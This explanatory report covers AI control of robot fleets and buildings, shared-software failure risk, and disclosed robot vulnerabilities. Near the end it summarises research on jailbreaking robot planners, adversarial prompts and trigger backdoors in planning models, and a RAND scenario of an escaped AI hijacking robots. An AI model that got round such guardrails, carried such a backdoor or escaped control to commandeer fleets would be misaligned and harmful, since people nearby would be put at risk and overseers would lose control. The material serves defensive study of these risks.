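# Updating, auditing and shutting down AI-controlled robots and buildings at scale

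## How AI control software reaches robots and buildings

An embodied system is a machine or building whose software senses the physical world and acts on it, such as a warehouse robot, a driverless taxi, or an office tower whose computers run the heating and door locks. Companies usually run these systems as fleets, in which many machines share software and one organisation manages them all. Engineers once wrote the rules for these machines line by line, but AI models now make a growing share of the decisions. Because the machines in a fleet often share one model, anyone who can change it can change how all of them behave. How well an operator can update, inspect or stop a fleet depends first on where in each machine the model acts and what can overrule it.

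Researchers more often use the term "embodied AI". Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, applies it to intelligent systems with physical bodies that perceive, decide and act in the real world, such as industrial robots and humanoids. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, describe it as the overlap between classical robots, which have bodies but little autonomy, and software agents, which have autonomy but no body. They admit that the label is partly marketing, meant to set recent products apart from traditional robotics. Both works deal mainly with robots and vehicles. AI-controlled buildings belong in the same class because their software also reads sensors and operates machinery near people, though that machinery consists of valves, fans and locks.

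### Inside a robot

The lowest layer of a robot consists of motors and the servo electronics that drive each joint to a commanded position or force. Above it, motion-control software converts a wanted movement into a rapid stream of joint commands and, in a legged machine, maintains balance. An AI planner or a vision-language-action model chooses the movement. The top layer is the fleet backend, usually in a data centre, which assigns tasks to the machines, monitors them and sends them updates. A simple safety controller, separate from these layers, can limit or stop the machine whatever its main software commands. On a factory arm or a warehouse vehicle, it typically reads the emergency-stop button and a laser scanner, and it slows the motors or cuts their power when a person comes too close.

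A vision-language-action model is an AI model that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. Developers start from a model that has learned from images and text on the web, then train it further on recorded robot movements until it puts out actions. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, write such a model in essence as a probability distribution:

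π(A | o), where A = [a₁, a₂, …, a_H]

Here o is what the robot observes at a given moment (the camera images, the instruction and the positions of its own joints) and A is a "chunk" of H future actions. Chunks help because the models compute a few times a second, while a robot needs commands tens of times a second. For example, a chunk of 50 actions played at 50 per second holds one second of movement. If the model crashes just after delivering that chunk, the arm can keep moving for up to a second. A lower layer therefore has to stop the robot if it must stop at once, because switching off the model does not do so.

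Designs differ in how much of the process between camera and motor a person can inspect. Some models, such as OpenVLA, are a single network that maps images straight to actions. In hierarchical designs, a high-level model produces an intermediate plan z, such as a subtask in words or a path across the image, and a low-level model turns z into actions. The formula then becomes the product π_low(A | o, z) × π_high(z | o). Engineers can read z, so it is an obvious thing to record. However, *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) points out that the low-level model usually receives the images and the instruction along with the plan, so ordinary training does not force it to act on the plan. A log of plans therefore shows what the high-level model proposed, but is weaker evidence of why the arm moved as it did.

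Part of the model may also run outside the robot. Kadam and Parsa describe Google's Gemini Robotics as dividing the work between a vision-language model in the cloud and an action decoder on the robot. Other developers have instead built models with under one billion parameters that run on consumer graphics processors. To learn what controls a robot, an operator has to ask about remote servers as well as the onboard computer.

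*Introducing Helix 02*, an announcement by the US humanoid maker Figure, describes three networks that together turn an instruction into movement. Given the instruction "Carry the bowls to the counter," the slowest network, System 2, interprets the scene and the words and produces a numerical representation of the goal. System 1 combines that goal with data from the cameras, the fingertip touch sensors and the joint positions, and sets targets for every joint 200 times a second. System 0, a network of 10 million parameters, turns those targets into motor commands 1,000 times a second. It also handles balance and contact with the ground, so it makes the correction when the bowls shift the robot's weight. Figure's evidence is its own video of a four-minute dishwasher task with 61 separate actions.

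Lower layers in such a chain can change or override commands from the layers above. The fleet backend can assign or cancel a task, but it is too remote to control individual footsteps. The planner proposes a movement, and motion control may alter it. In the design of *HWAM* (2026), a paper on humanoids, a whole-body controller adapts the high-level model's reference movements to the robot's actual dynamics before the joint servos carry them out. The paper calls the resulting difference the action–execution gap. The division is the same when a general-purpose model takes the planner's place. In *HITCH* (2026), a vision-language model operates a humanoid by calling separate functions for its body, hands, walking and gaze. A planner converts each call into a whole-body movement, a tracking controller follows that movement at 50 steps a second, and the model then receives its next observation.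 The safety controller outranks all of these layers, and in a sound design no software above it can lift a stop it has imposed.

That rule protects people only if the machine has such a controller. Figure writes that System 0, its balance controller, makes every motion smooth, safe and stable. But System 0 is itself a learned network, which replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code, and a bad update could damage it like any other part of the model. The announcement mentions no separate safety controller, though the robot may still have one. The wider industry has little settled practice to follow. Wang (2026), an analyst at the market research firm Interact Analysis, lists the lack of established safety standards among the key barriers to using humanoids close to people in *Humanoid robot production surges*.

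### Inside a building

A building has slower machinery than a robot and usually older software. Sensors measure temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide, and detect whether anyone is in a room. Field controllers, small computers near the equipment, read the sensors and drive valves, dampers and fans. Above them, the supervisory part of the building management system (BMS) runs schedules, collects alarms and gives staff a screen for managing heating, cooling, ventilation, lighting and often the doors. These devices often come from different makers. BACnet, an open protocol from the US engineering society ASHRAE, lets them work together. Each device presents its values, such as a room temperature, as standard objects that other devices can read and sometimes write.

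The newest layer is the AI optimiser. It usually writes setpoints, the target values that controllers work to hold, and leaves the layers below to operate equipment such as valves. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Building Energy Management Control Systems* (Srivastava, 2025), a brief from the American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy, lists weather forecasts, occupancy, past consumption and electricity prices as inputs to such software, and heating, cooling, lighting, pumps and lifts as systems it adjusts.

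Suppose the optimiser forecasts that an office floor will empty at four o'clock and raises its cooling setpoint from 22 °C to 24 °C (all numbers here are invented). The BMS accepts the new setpoint because staff have allowed any value from 20 to 26 °C, and sends it over BACnet to the floor's field controller. This controller opens the chilled-water valve by 25 per cent for every degree the room is above the setpoint. With the room at 23.5 °C, the valve was 1.5 × 25 = 37.5 per cent open under the old setpoint. The room is half a degree below the new setpoint, so the controller closes the valve, with no manual adjustment or change to its program, and the floor warms towards 24 °C. The sensors report the new temperature and the optimiser calculates again.

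The BMS could have overruled the optimiser by rejecting a value outside its limits. A technician could also have fixed the setpoint by hand; BACnet ranks commands by priority, so the technician's can be set to override the optimiser's. Below the software, a frost thermostat or a fire-alarm relay can shut down a fan regardless of the controller's commands. These devices are a building's closest equivalent to a robot's safety controller. An optimiser that bypasses the BMS and writes straight to the field controllers is subject to fewer of these checks. Buildings respond over minutes or hours, which gives staff a chance to step in but also makes mistakes harder to notice. James McHale, who heads the market research firm Memoori, warns in Messe Frankfurt's *AI in Commercial Buildings 2026* (2026) that sensor data in buildings is noisy and that consequences are slow to appear.

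### Four ways in

The simplest way to spread AI control is to sell new machines with the model already installed. The pace depends on how fast factories can build the machines, though copying software shortens setup at the customer's site. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026), executives of the Shanghai robot maker AgiBot said that their first workstation at a customer's plant took about four months to go live and later copies took one to two weeks.

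An over-the-air update sends new software, settings or an AI model over a network to machines that customers already own. It can greatly change what a general-purpose robot does, because the joints and grippers set only outer limits, such as how far the robot reaches and how much it lifts. Within those limits, the model's parameters determine how the robot moves in a given scene. With new parameters, the same arm may take on a new task, or do the old one faster or more roughly. Kadam and Parsa report measured gains from two changes to robot models. One recipe for further training raised OpenVLA's average score on a standard test of robot tasks from 76.5 to 97.1 per cent and its throughput 26-fold. Another method, RECAP, learns from demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and experts' interventions. Its developers applied it to laundry folding, espresso making and box assembly, and on the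 hardest of these it more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate.

A software update like this doesn't change the robot's body, so a physical inspection won't detect it, and a safety test from the day of sale covers only the software installed that day. A good score on a standard test doesn't guarantee reliability either, since Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some models with near-perfect scores fail after small changes to the scene. Hardware still limits what an update can do. Helix 02's finer hand skills, for example, depend on palm cameras and fingertip sensors that arrived with a new robot, Figure 03. Liu expects software and platform updates to spread improvements faster than sector regulators can adjust, but calls this a potential outcome, not yet an established one, because most general-model systems are still in research, pilots or early sales, and site integration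 and safety certification slow them further.

A single model can also serve many manufacturers. Older robot software fitted one machine and one job, but newer models accept an extra input that identifies the robot, which lets them control quite different bodies. Kadam and Parsa report in their survey that Gemini Robotics 1.5 transfers skills between a two-armed research platform, a pair of Franka arms and the humanoid Apollo, while a navigation model called NavFoM covers four-legged robots, drones, wheeled robots and cars. A developer can license such a model to several manufacturers or publish it for anyone to adapt. In Liu's view, this shifts control to the model or platform provider, who shapes what the machines can do, while the effects on safety and work occur at sites the provider may never see. The evidence that this route works technically is stronger than the evidence of its commercial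 use, since Liu also finds that direct deployment data for such systems "remain thin".

A supplier can connect an optimiser to a building's existing building management system (BMS). BrainBox AI, a Canadian company since bought by Trane Technologies, did this in 616 stores of the US retailer Dollar Tree. According to Srivastava, BrainBox kept the existing rooftop heating and cooling units and energy management system, and used on-site servers linked to the cloud. Staff labelled each unit in a standard way and tested the algorithms at every store. Within two months, 400 stores were running autonomously. Srivastava, who draws largely on BrainBox's own account, reports first-year savings of 7,980,916 kWh and $1,028,159, or about 13,000 kWh and $1,670 per store.

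This route changed more sites more quickly than any other in these examples, but it needs a digital system in the building to connect to. McHale estimates that 87 per cent of commercial buildings have no digital systems at all. In the US, 94 per cent of commercial buildings are smaller than 50,000 square feet, and only 13 per cent of those have any automation system. Software sent this way therefore reaches large buildings and centrally managed chains first.

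### Machines shipped and machines at work

AgiBot's executives claimed in mid-2026 that the company had produced 15,000 humanoid robots by June. AGIBOT (2026) had announced the 10,000th in March, and *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, later gave a figure of 20,000 by September. The company has an obvious interest in these numbers, and its home city and state media repeated them without visibly checking them. They are still plausible. Wang puts AgiBot's 2025 output at more than 5,000, and Counterpoint Research (2026), a firm that sells market data, counts 9,700 shipped in the first half of 2026, for a total of about 14,700.

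Counts of humanoid robots depend on whether they include models on wheels. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) reports that Unitree, AgiBot's main rival, objects to AgiBot including them. Unitree, which has an interest in its own ranking, claims 18,000 two-legged machines over its history. Counterpoint Research includes AgiBot's wheeled models and counts more than 22,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026. Its latest count, published in ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) on 4 December, adds more than 16,000 in the third quarter, for a nine-month total of over 38,000.

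Wang estimates that of more than 20,000 humanoid robots made in 2025, only about 10 per cent, or some 2,000, went into real-world applications, mostly in small trials that depended on subsidies, strategic investment or supply-chain ties. He expects near-term use to stay mainly semi-autonomous, with fixed rules or a remote human operator for certain tasks. Interact Analysis sells the study behind this estimate, but the low figure is unlikely to be a sales pitch to manufacturers, who would not welcome it. Fortune (2026) describes buyers consistent with the estimate, including corporate and academic laboratories buying for research and, according to Morgan Stanley, Chinese state-owned enterprises, which placed many of the 2025 orders.

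Analysts disagree about how fast this is changing. Counterpoint Research assigns more than 60 per cent of first-half 2026 shipments to entertainment and to research or data production, 19 per cent to service and guidance, 13 per cent to manufacturing and 5 per cent to logistics. IDC (2026), another market research firm, had placed over 85 per cent of deployments in performances, education, data collection and guided tours. But Smart Analytics Global, cited in TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026), attributes more than 70 per cent of first-half shipments to industrial and commercial uses. Counterpoint's shares for service, manufacturing and logistics total about 37 per cent, so the two firms must be defining the categories differently or counting different machines. The lower figure for factory work looks safer, because Counterpoint's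 third-quarter report still places manufacturing and logistics at the proof-of-concept stage, with most of the growth in parks, shops and other public places.

AgiBot's own flagship case supports this. In March the company announced that its work on a tablet production line at Longcheer Technology had "entered scaled production". The account from the summer describes eight robots there in continuous "prototype validation" from 23 to 28 June, with a claimed success rate of 100 per cent in telling good products from bad. This six-day demonstration is of some interest, but it involved far fewer than 15,000 machines.

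Robotaxis show the reverse pattern, with few vehicles doing a great deal of unsupervised work. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) puts the fleet of Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, at roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026. The plan in the title comes from unnamed sources cited by the news site Semafor. Data from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the service, are better evidence of work done. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses these data to report 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, about 51,000 a day, although nearly half of Waymo's miles carried no passenger. "Driverless" means that nobody in the car is driving, and Stumpf notes that a growing fleet also needs teleoperators.

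Liu cites 295,045 new industrial robots in China in 2024, 54 per cent of world demand, but most are conventional machines, and the statistics do not identify which use a reusable general model. Counting warehouse robots would not show what share of the work runs unsupervised, because robots may take over internal transport while people still pick, pack and handle exceptions. Liu finds no widely adopted public framework that tracks this share.

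### How far AI control of buildings has gone

The totals for buildings are larger and harder to interpret. Memoori's *AI Strategies of the Smart Building Incumbents* (2026) reports that BrainBox AI was in over 14,000 buildings when Trane bought it in January 2025, and that Carrier's Abound platform is in over 63,000 "optimized" buildings. Honeywell's Niagara has more than a million installations, but it connects building devices and is not itself an AI product. Memoori notes that none of the nine large suppliers it compares reports AI revenue separately, so buyers cannot verify how much of this use is paid for.

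"Optimised" can also mean anything from a dashboard to direct control. McHale gives typical energy savings of 2–3 per cent for dashboards, around 9 per cent for software that detects faults, and 12–13 per cent for autonomous supervisory control in independently evaluated programmes. Across AI products, suppliers commonly claim savings of 20–50 per cent, while independent evaluators find 3–15 per cent. In a New York State programme with 654 sites, suppliers reported about twice the savings that measurement confirmed. McHale's firm sells the research behind these numbers, though the gap he describes does not favour the suppliers.

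He also reports that, as of early 2026, there was no confirmed evidence anywhere of autonomous control across several building systems in production. Products on sale appear to contradict him. Johnson Controls bought Nantum AI at the end of April 2026, and ABI Research's *Johnson Controls Acquires Nantum AI to Expand Real-Time Building Optimization* describes Nantum's software as a closed loop that adjusts airflow in real time, measures the result and recalibrates, with no person approving each step. At the office tower Bentall Five, ABI Research reports 11 per cent less energy use and 12 per cent lower carbon emissions, which is within the range that independent evaluators find elsewhere. Trane sells autonomous heating and cooling control built on BrainBox's software.

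The two accounts are consistent because they concern software with different scopes. Nantum controls air and water systems, but both are parts of heating and cooling. McHale's finding concerns software that would run several of a building's systems together, such as ventilation, lighting and access, and act on all of them without staff. This distinction may not last long. Johnson Controls is adding Nantum to OpenBlue, one of the platforms that Memoori describes as gathering data from heating, fire, security and energy systems in one place. Software that can read data from all those systems is closer to acting on them.

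Later assessments have changed little. Hanselman and Roth (2026) judge that fully autonomous operation may be some time off (*Smart buildings and AI*, an S&P Global podcast of 26 May). In June, Memoori still treated Trane's product as the test case for autonomous heating and cooling at scale. McHale forecasts that optimisers will supervise whole portfolios of buildings in the late 2020s, and that limited autonomy within particular subsystems will come only in the following decade. For now, an operator looking for AI that can change something in a building should first check the heating and cooling plant and the account the optimiser uses to write its setpoints.

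## How shared software changes the threat

Consider a fleet of 10,000 robots with two kinds of fault (the numbers are invented). One kind strikes each robot separately, with a chance of 1 in 10,000 per robot per day. The other lies in software that all the robots run, and each day it has a chance of 1 in 10,000 of stopping the entire fleet. On average, the two cost the operator the same:

Separate faults: 10,000 robots × 1/10,000 = 1 robot stopped per day

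Shared fault: 1/10,000 × 10,000 robots = 1 robot stopped per day

The two kinds of fault stop the same number of robots on average, but the risks are very different. With separate faults, the operator loses about one robot on a typical day and can expect to lose ten or more on the same day only about once in 25,000 years. The shared fault stops all 10,000 robots at once, about every 10,000 days, or 27 years, and the chance of this happening at least once in a five-year service life is about 17 per cent. A repair crew that can restart 200 robots a day could easily keep up with the separate faults, but would need 50 days to recover from the shared one.

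Reliability engineers call the shared case a common-cause failure: one fault that makes many machines fail together. A standard way to estimate it is the beta-factor model, which nuclear engineers developed in the 1970s. If a component fails at a total rate λ, the model assigns a fraction β of that rate to causes that hit all similar components at once, and the remaining (1 − β)λ to causes that hit one component alone. Engineers use it mostly to judge how much a backup is worth. Suppose a robot has two identical stop circuits, each of which fails on 1 demand in 1,000 (p = 0.001). If the failures were independent, both circuits would fail together on one demand in a million. With β = 0.05, the chance becomes:

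βp + [(1 − β)p]² = 0.00005 + 0.0000009 ≈ 0.000051

That is about 51 times higher. A third identical circuit would hardly help, because βp would stay the same. A backup of a different design lowers β, which is one reason to keep a robot's safety controller separate from its main software.

Across a fleet, β depends on the type of fault. Gearboxes mostly wear out one at a time, whereas a bad update or a leaked password affects every machine that has it. The model is crude, since a real flaw may exist in only some versions of the software. It also treats failures as random, but an attacker who knows of a shared flaw can choose when to exploit it, so the 27-year interval cannot be used to predict deliberate attacks.

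An operator can still limit how many robots fail at once by splitting them into separate groups. Suppose the 10,000 robots ran as ten equal groups, each with its own software and passwords and an independent daily failure risk of 1 in 10,000. A group would fail about every 2.7 years. Failures would still average one robot a day, but a shared fault would normally stop 1,000 robots instead of 10,000.

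### Robots with the same key

The most direct way to attack many machines is to extract a secret from one that also works on the rest. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, built this weakness into its Go2 and B2 four-legged robots and its G1 and H1 humanoids. The security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed it on 20 September 2025 under the name UniPwn. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), the flaw was in the Bluetooth connection that owners used to set up a robot's Wi-Fi. All the robots accepted the same built-in encryption keys, which Makris had already published. They also had a weak identity check and did not screen the data they received, so anyone within Bluetooth range could take complete control.

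The researchers' published demonstration only reboots a robot. Makris said an intruder could also plant software that sends out data and blocks firmware updates without the owner noticing. If he is right, operators could not rely on a later update to clean infected robots and might have to repair each one by hand. Unitree stopped answering the researchers in July 2025, then announced on 29 September that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. BeyondMachines' *Command injection vulnerabilities reported in Unitree robots* lists four catalogued vulnerabilities, with severity scores from 4.7 to 8.2 on a ten-point scale.

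A similar weakness affects the updates themselves. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the catalogue of Spain's national cybersecurity agency, describes firmware encryption that relies on key material outsiders can obtain. Someone could therefore alter an update that a robot might still trust. The flaw appeared to affect Unitree's whole range in February 2026. However, the same entry in the US database, NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), adds that nobody had publicly documented a way to insert an altered package into the update process at that time.

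Olivier Laflamme, another researcher, disclosed two more ways to take over a Unitree robot on 27 August 2026, under the name UniBLEed. Both work on the G1 EDU, the version sold for research and teaching, with firmware up to 1.5.2. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) describes a flaw that an attacker on a nearby network can exploit, and its *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) describes one that works over Bluetooth without pairing or a password. Both entries give a high severity rating. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), the Bluetooth route can give full control of the computer that moves the robot. That computer is below the AI planner, so a filter on the planner's instructions would not stop the intruder.

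UniBLEed also shows that giving each robot its own key is not enough. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) explains that a Unitree cloud service would give a robot's secret key to any logged-in user without checking who owned the robot. Unitree added this check in July 2026, before the disclosure. As The Hacker News noted in August, users could then no longer get the keys to other people's robots this way, though owners could still recover the keys to their own. Laflamme reports that on 1 September Unitree released firmware 1.5.5.0, which is supposed to block the attack, but he has not tested it.

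### Spread from robot to robot

Makris and Finisterre called UniPwn "wormable", meaning that an infected robot could find other Unitree robots within Bluetooth range and infect them automatically, but their published demonstration does not do this. Laflamme made the same claim for UniBLEed and tested it, but with just two robots in one room, according to Security Affairs' *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (2026). The evidence therefore covers a single step from one G1 to another, and no public test has shown a chain of infections through a fleet.

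An infection would keep spreading only if each infected robot passed it to more than one other, on average, before someone cleaned it. Robots in separate homes are mostly out of each other's Bluetooth range. In a warehouse or laboratory with dozens of G1s close together, the average could be well above one if their firmware were vulnerable, but nobody has published a measurement. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* cautions that spread in practice depends on how operators configure and patch their robots. After UniPwn, Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot-security company Alias Robotics, advised owners to turn off Bluetooth and keep the robots on an isolated Wi-Fi network.

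### The cloud service and the maker

A flaw in a fleet's backend can let an attacker control robots without being near them. Shark vacuum cleaners are a clear example. Each vacuum has a digital certificate that identifies it to Shark's cloud service. Some certificates carried permissions for every vacuum in the same cloud region instead of just one, according to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Shark Vacuum Flaw Could Let Attackers Control Other Vacuums Region-Wide* (2026). A researcher known as tokay0 used the certificate from one vacuum he owned to take over another and watch its camera feed as it drove around.

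He also watched one region for 24 hours and counted 1,517,605 serial numbers. Vacuums with 673,816 of those numbers (44 per cent) sent a reply that he takes as a sign that they could run such commands. He did not test or control those machines, so the count measures potential reach. The second vacuum was a newer model whose certificate had the correct limits, so it could not command other vacuums. However, it still obeyed commands sent with an older model's certificate, so Shark had to correct the older vacuums' permissions to protect the newer ones.

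The shared service also made the repair quick once the company acted, because SharkNinja, the maker, could change the permissions on its own servers without updating any vacuum. Tokay0 sent the company the details in March and published his findings on 13 July. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., he records the flaw as fixed on 20 July, and there is no public evidence that criminals used it. A similar case had emerged in February. *DJI Romo Robot Vacuum Security Flaw Allowed Remote Camera and Data Access* (Tatar, 2026) reports that a flaw exposed live video, sound and home maps from thousands of DJI vacuums until DJI issued automatic patches.

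Attackers have used this route against other equipment. GL.iNet, a Chinese router maker, discovered on 20 November 2026 that someone had broken into its remote management service and installed malware on customers' devices. Help Net Security's *GL.iNet cloud compromise hits routers and KVMs, older backdoors also found* (2026) reports that one of the company's service partners checked 199 routers and found signs of this attack or an older intrusion on 166 (83 per cent). The partner checked only routers it managed and could reach, so that share may not hold for other customers. Fixing the cloud service did not remove the malware from the routers, and GL.iNet warned that neither of the two available checks could guarantee that a device was clean. A robot operator in the same position would have to secure the backend first and then inspect every machine.

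The maker can use its own access in ways customers do not expect. IEEE Spectrum reports that Mayoral-Vilches found Unitree robots sending data to servers in China without notifying their owners. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) examined the hardware and software of a Unitree G1 and found some sophisticated protection, including two layers of encryption. It still concludes that such a robot can leak data and be used to break into other systems. Remote access for maintenance is common in vehicles too, and a Norwegian operator's test found it in a Chinese-made Yutong bus. A dishonest employee, a government that pressures the maker, or a thief with the right credentials could use the same channel that lets the maker repair a fleet.

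### How common the flaws are

The Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, published a database of disclosed flaws in robots, drones and related AI software on 2 December 2026. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that 255 of the database's records concern robots. Attackers could exploit 167 of these (65.5 per cent) over a network without logging in or relying on any action by a user. The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 of the robot flaws, about half, compared with 90 per cent of the flaws in AI software. It judged that 81 of the robot flaws could seriously affect physical safety, though it stresses that this figure is its own analysis and not a count of attacks.

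These percentages describe published flaws, not the share of robots at risk. Mayoral-Vilches points out that researchers have concentrated on Unitree partly because its robots are affordable and easy to obtain. A maker whose robots nobody can buy and take apart may have few entries in the database without being any safer.

Some flaws also threaten an operator's ability to stop a machine. INCIBE has reported three in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that Ghost Robotics sells to armed forces and security teams. One lets anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi steer it or send the emergency stop, and another lets an attacker disconnect the real operator and prevent them from regaining control. INCIBE reported no fix. These attacks require access to the robot's local network, so they do not reach a whole fleet at once. But an operator whose only stop command uses that network could be unable to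 stop the robot during an attack.

Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK*, tried to measure a robot's security more systematically. They screened 530 papers and used 89 of them to list 39 kinds of attack and 35 defences. They then built a table that matches attacks with defences and gives more weight to more serious risks. They used it to score the security maturity of three humanoids, Pepper (a social robot), Unitree's G1 EDU and Digit. The scores ranged from 39.9 to 79.5 per cent.

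A score of 79.5 per cent summarises the defences in a robot's design, not the share of attacks it repels. The score depends on which attacks the researchers included and how they weighted them. The range of scores suggests that buyers can find large differences between products. A robot's score also applies to others with the same hardware and software, because they lack the same defences.

### Attacks through the AI model

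The cases so far exploit ordinary software around the AI model. The model adds another shared weakness, because people can steer it with words, and wording that works on one copy is likely to work on others. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) tested this with jailbreaks, prompts that lead a model to ignore its safety training. The researchers' program, RoboPAIR, used one language model to write prompts and another to judge the replies, and checked that each reply was a command the robot could carry out.

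The researchers tried it on a self-driving model from Nvidia, a wheeled Jackal robot with GPT-4o as its planner, and a Unitree Go2 that used GPT-3.5. They had full access to the Nvidia model's workings, partial knowledge of the Jackal's system, and only ordinary user access to the Go2. In all three cases, their success rate was often 100 per cent. Those language models are now old, so this result can't be used to judge current ones. It still matters because it showed that refusals learned from chat did not reliably carry over to physical actions.

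Jones, Robey and colleagues later found a more basic problem in vision-language-action models. In *Adversarial Attacks on Robotic Vision Language Action Models* (2025), they showed that adding text to an instruction could make commonly used models produce almost any movement they were capable of. A chatbot can refuse a request because its meaning is harmful, but a robot arm's movement has no harmful meaning by itself and is dangerous only if a person or something fragile is in the way. A model trained to refuse harmful words may therefore not refuse a dangerous movement.

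A jailbreak still has to reach each robot through some channel for instructions, but a backdoor can arrive with the model. A backdoor is a hidden response, added during training, that stays inactive until a particular trigger appears. In *Robo-Troj* (2025), Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues built backdoors into language models that plan robot tasks. The models planned normally until a trigger word appeared in the instruction, and then produced a harmful plan. If a supplier unknowingly distributed such a model, every customer's robots would contain the same backdoor, and tests without the trigger would not reveal it.

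PROTEA, a defence that Altaweel and colleagues developed for the 2026 IROS robotics conference, adds a second language model that judges a robot's plan before the robot carries it out. This does not require knowing the trigger, because the second model examines the resulting plan. Judging a plan is harder than judging a single command, because a step that is safe alone may be dangerous after earlier steps or near certain objects. The team therefore designed PROTEA to handle crowded scenes and long sequences of actions. They tested several language models as judges on harmless plans and on plans with harmful steps hidden to varying degrees.

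*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, another guardrail, which relies less on a language model's judgement. A separate language model, which never sees the user's possibly malicious prompt, combines general safety rules with the robot's map of its surroundings. A rule against blocking exits, for example, becomes a ban on stopping in front of a particular door. The system writes these limits in formal logic, and a conventional algorithm then changes the proposed plan as little as possible to satisfy them. Under the strongest jailbreak attacks in the paper, RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92 per cent to below 2.5 per cent, with no loss of performance on safe tasks.

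With a 2.5 per cent failure rate, an attack on 10,000 robots would get past the guardrail on at most about 250 if failures were independent. But all the robots would run the same guardrail, so a prompt that defeats it on one robot might defeat it on every robot in similar surroundings. None of these experiments tested a fleet. The guardrails check only what the planner proposes, so they don't protect against an intruder who controls the computer that moves the joints.

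### An attack on 700 sites

Attackers have already caused physical damage at many sites at once. On the night of 11–12 October 2026, they changed the defrost settings of commercial refrigerators across France so that the units heated up. The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks* reports that they targeted 700 sites, mostly supermarkets but also butchers, food factories and a slaughterhouse. ABC News' *What to know about 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on refrigerators in France* (2026) quotes the French cybersecurity agency's report of at least 15 fires and large losses of goods. One supermarket owner estimated the national cost at up to tens of millions of euros.

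France blames units of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and Iran calls the accusation baseless. The French agencies cite shared digital infrastructure, a pattern that matches earlier attacks, and traces of Farsi, but according to The Straits Times, reporters could not establish exactly how the agencies reached their conclusion. In November, a second wave of attacks hit more than 100 sites across Europe and forced staff at French blood banks to move some of their stock.

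Competing chains, including Carrefour, Leclerc and Intermarché, suffered damage on the same night. Many had bought equipment from the same supplier, though they do not share an owner or a fleet backend. Cybernews' *Covert operation saves tens of thousands of UK fridges from rogue hackers* identifies the supplier as the Danish company Danfoss. The supplier said several of the units were obsolete or ran outdated firmware. Two months earlier, Climate Control News' *Warning to update controllers* (2026) had reported severe flaws in controllers from Danfoss and a rival, Copeland, and urged owners to install the fixes both companies had released. It is unclear whether the attackers used those flaws.

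Refrigerators already heat up briefly to defrost, and the attackers made them do it for too long. This did not need a sophisticated AI model or a new capability in the machines. Help Net Security's *US agencies warn attackers are targeting refrigeration systems that protect food* (2026) reports that five US agencies advised operators to take controllers off the internet, set safe limits on the devices below them, and raise an alarm if a value goes outside its limits. Because the attack overused a normal function, limits on the devices work as a defence even after an intrusion. The same kind of limits restrain an AI optimiser in an office building.

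Britain may have avoided a similar attack by acting early. After the French attack, researchers found a major flaw in controllers that are common in British shops and made by another supplier, RDM. Retailers, government bodies and security firms then took thousands of controllers off the open internet, in some cases by visiting the sites. RDM released new firmware but disputes the comparison with France, saying an attacker would have needed to obtain a piece of hardware.

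No mass physical attack involving robots appears to be on the public record. Surve and colleagues knew of no major public attack on humanoids in August 2025, and the later Unitree and Shark cases were demonstrations by researchers. Centrum.cz's *Mapa bytu z robotického vysavače* (2026) reports that attackers exploited a flaw in one brand of robot vacuum between 2024 and 2026, but it does not name the brand or describe any physical damage.

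### Could someone take over robots on a mass scale?

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the US research organisation RAND, warns that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. In its scenario, robots are common and many share a flaw. A hostile state, or an AI system that has escaped human control, exploits the flaw to give the robots new instructions. The most dangerous robots can move freely, handle objects and run onboard artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. These robots could carry out a complex plan with little further guidance.

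The paper distinguishes attackers by the harm they could do. An individual might use hijacked robots to stalk someone or, at worst, to kill many people in a single event. An organised group could mount a terror campaign, and a state could wage something close to war. The paper gives the example of an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, in which robots and drones carry explosives to oil and gas tanks while driverless vehicles block the roads to emergency services. It estimates that about a million people live or work in the area at risk, and that the attack would disrupt a third of US container shipping.

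Shared flaws are the best-supported part of this argument. One certificate in Shark's cloud service could potentially reach hundreds of thousands of machines, and UniPwn affected four Unitree models. AI may also make such flaws easier to find. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports a test by Anthropic in which its Claude models, given only the code, found 11 of 21 known logic errors. But each of the robot flaws affected only one maker's machines. To control "millions of robots", an attacker would need flaws in several makes, a flaw in a common supplier's product, or a flaw in the robots of one maker with a very large market share.

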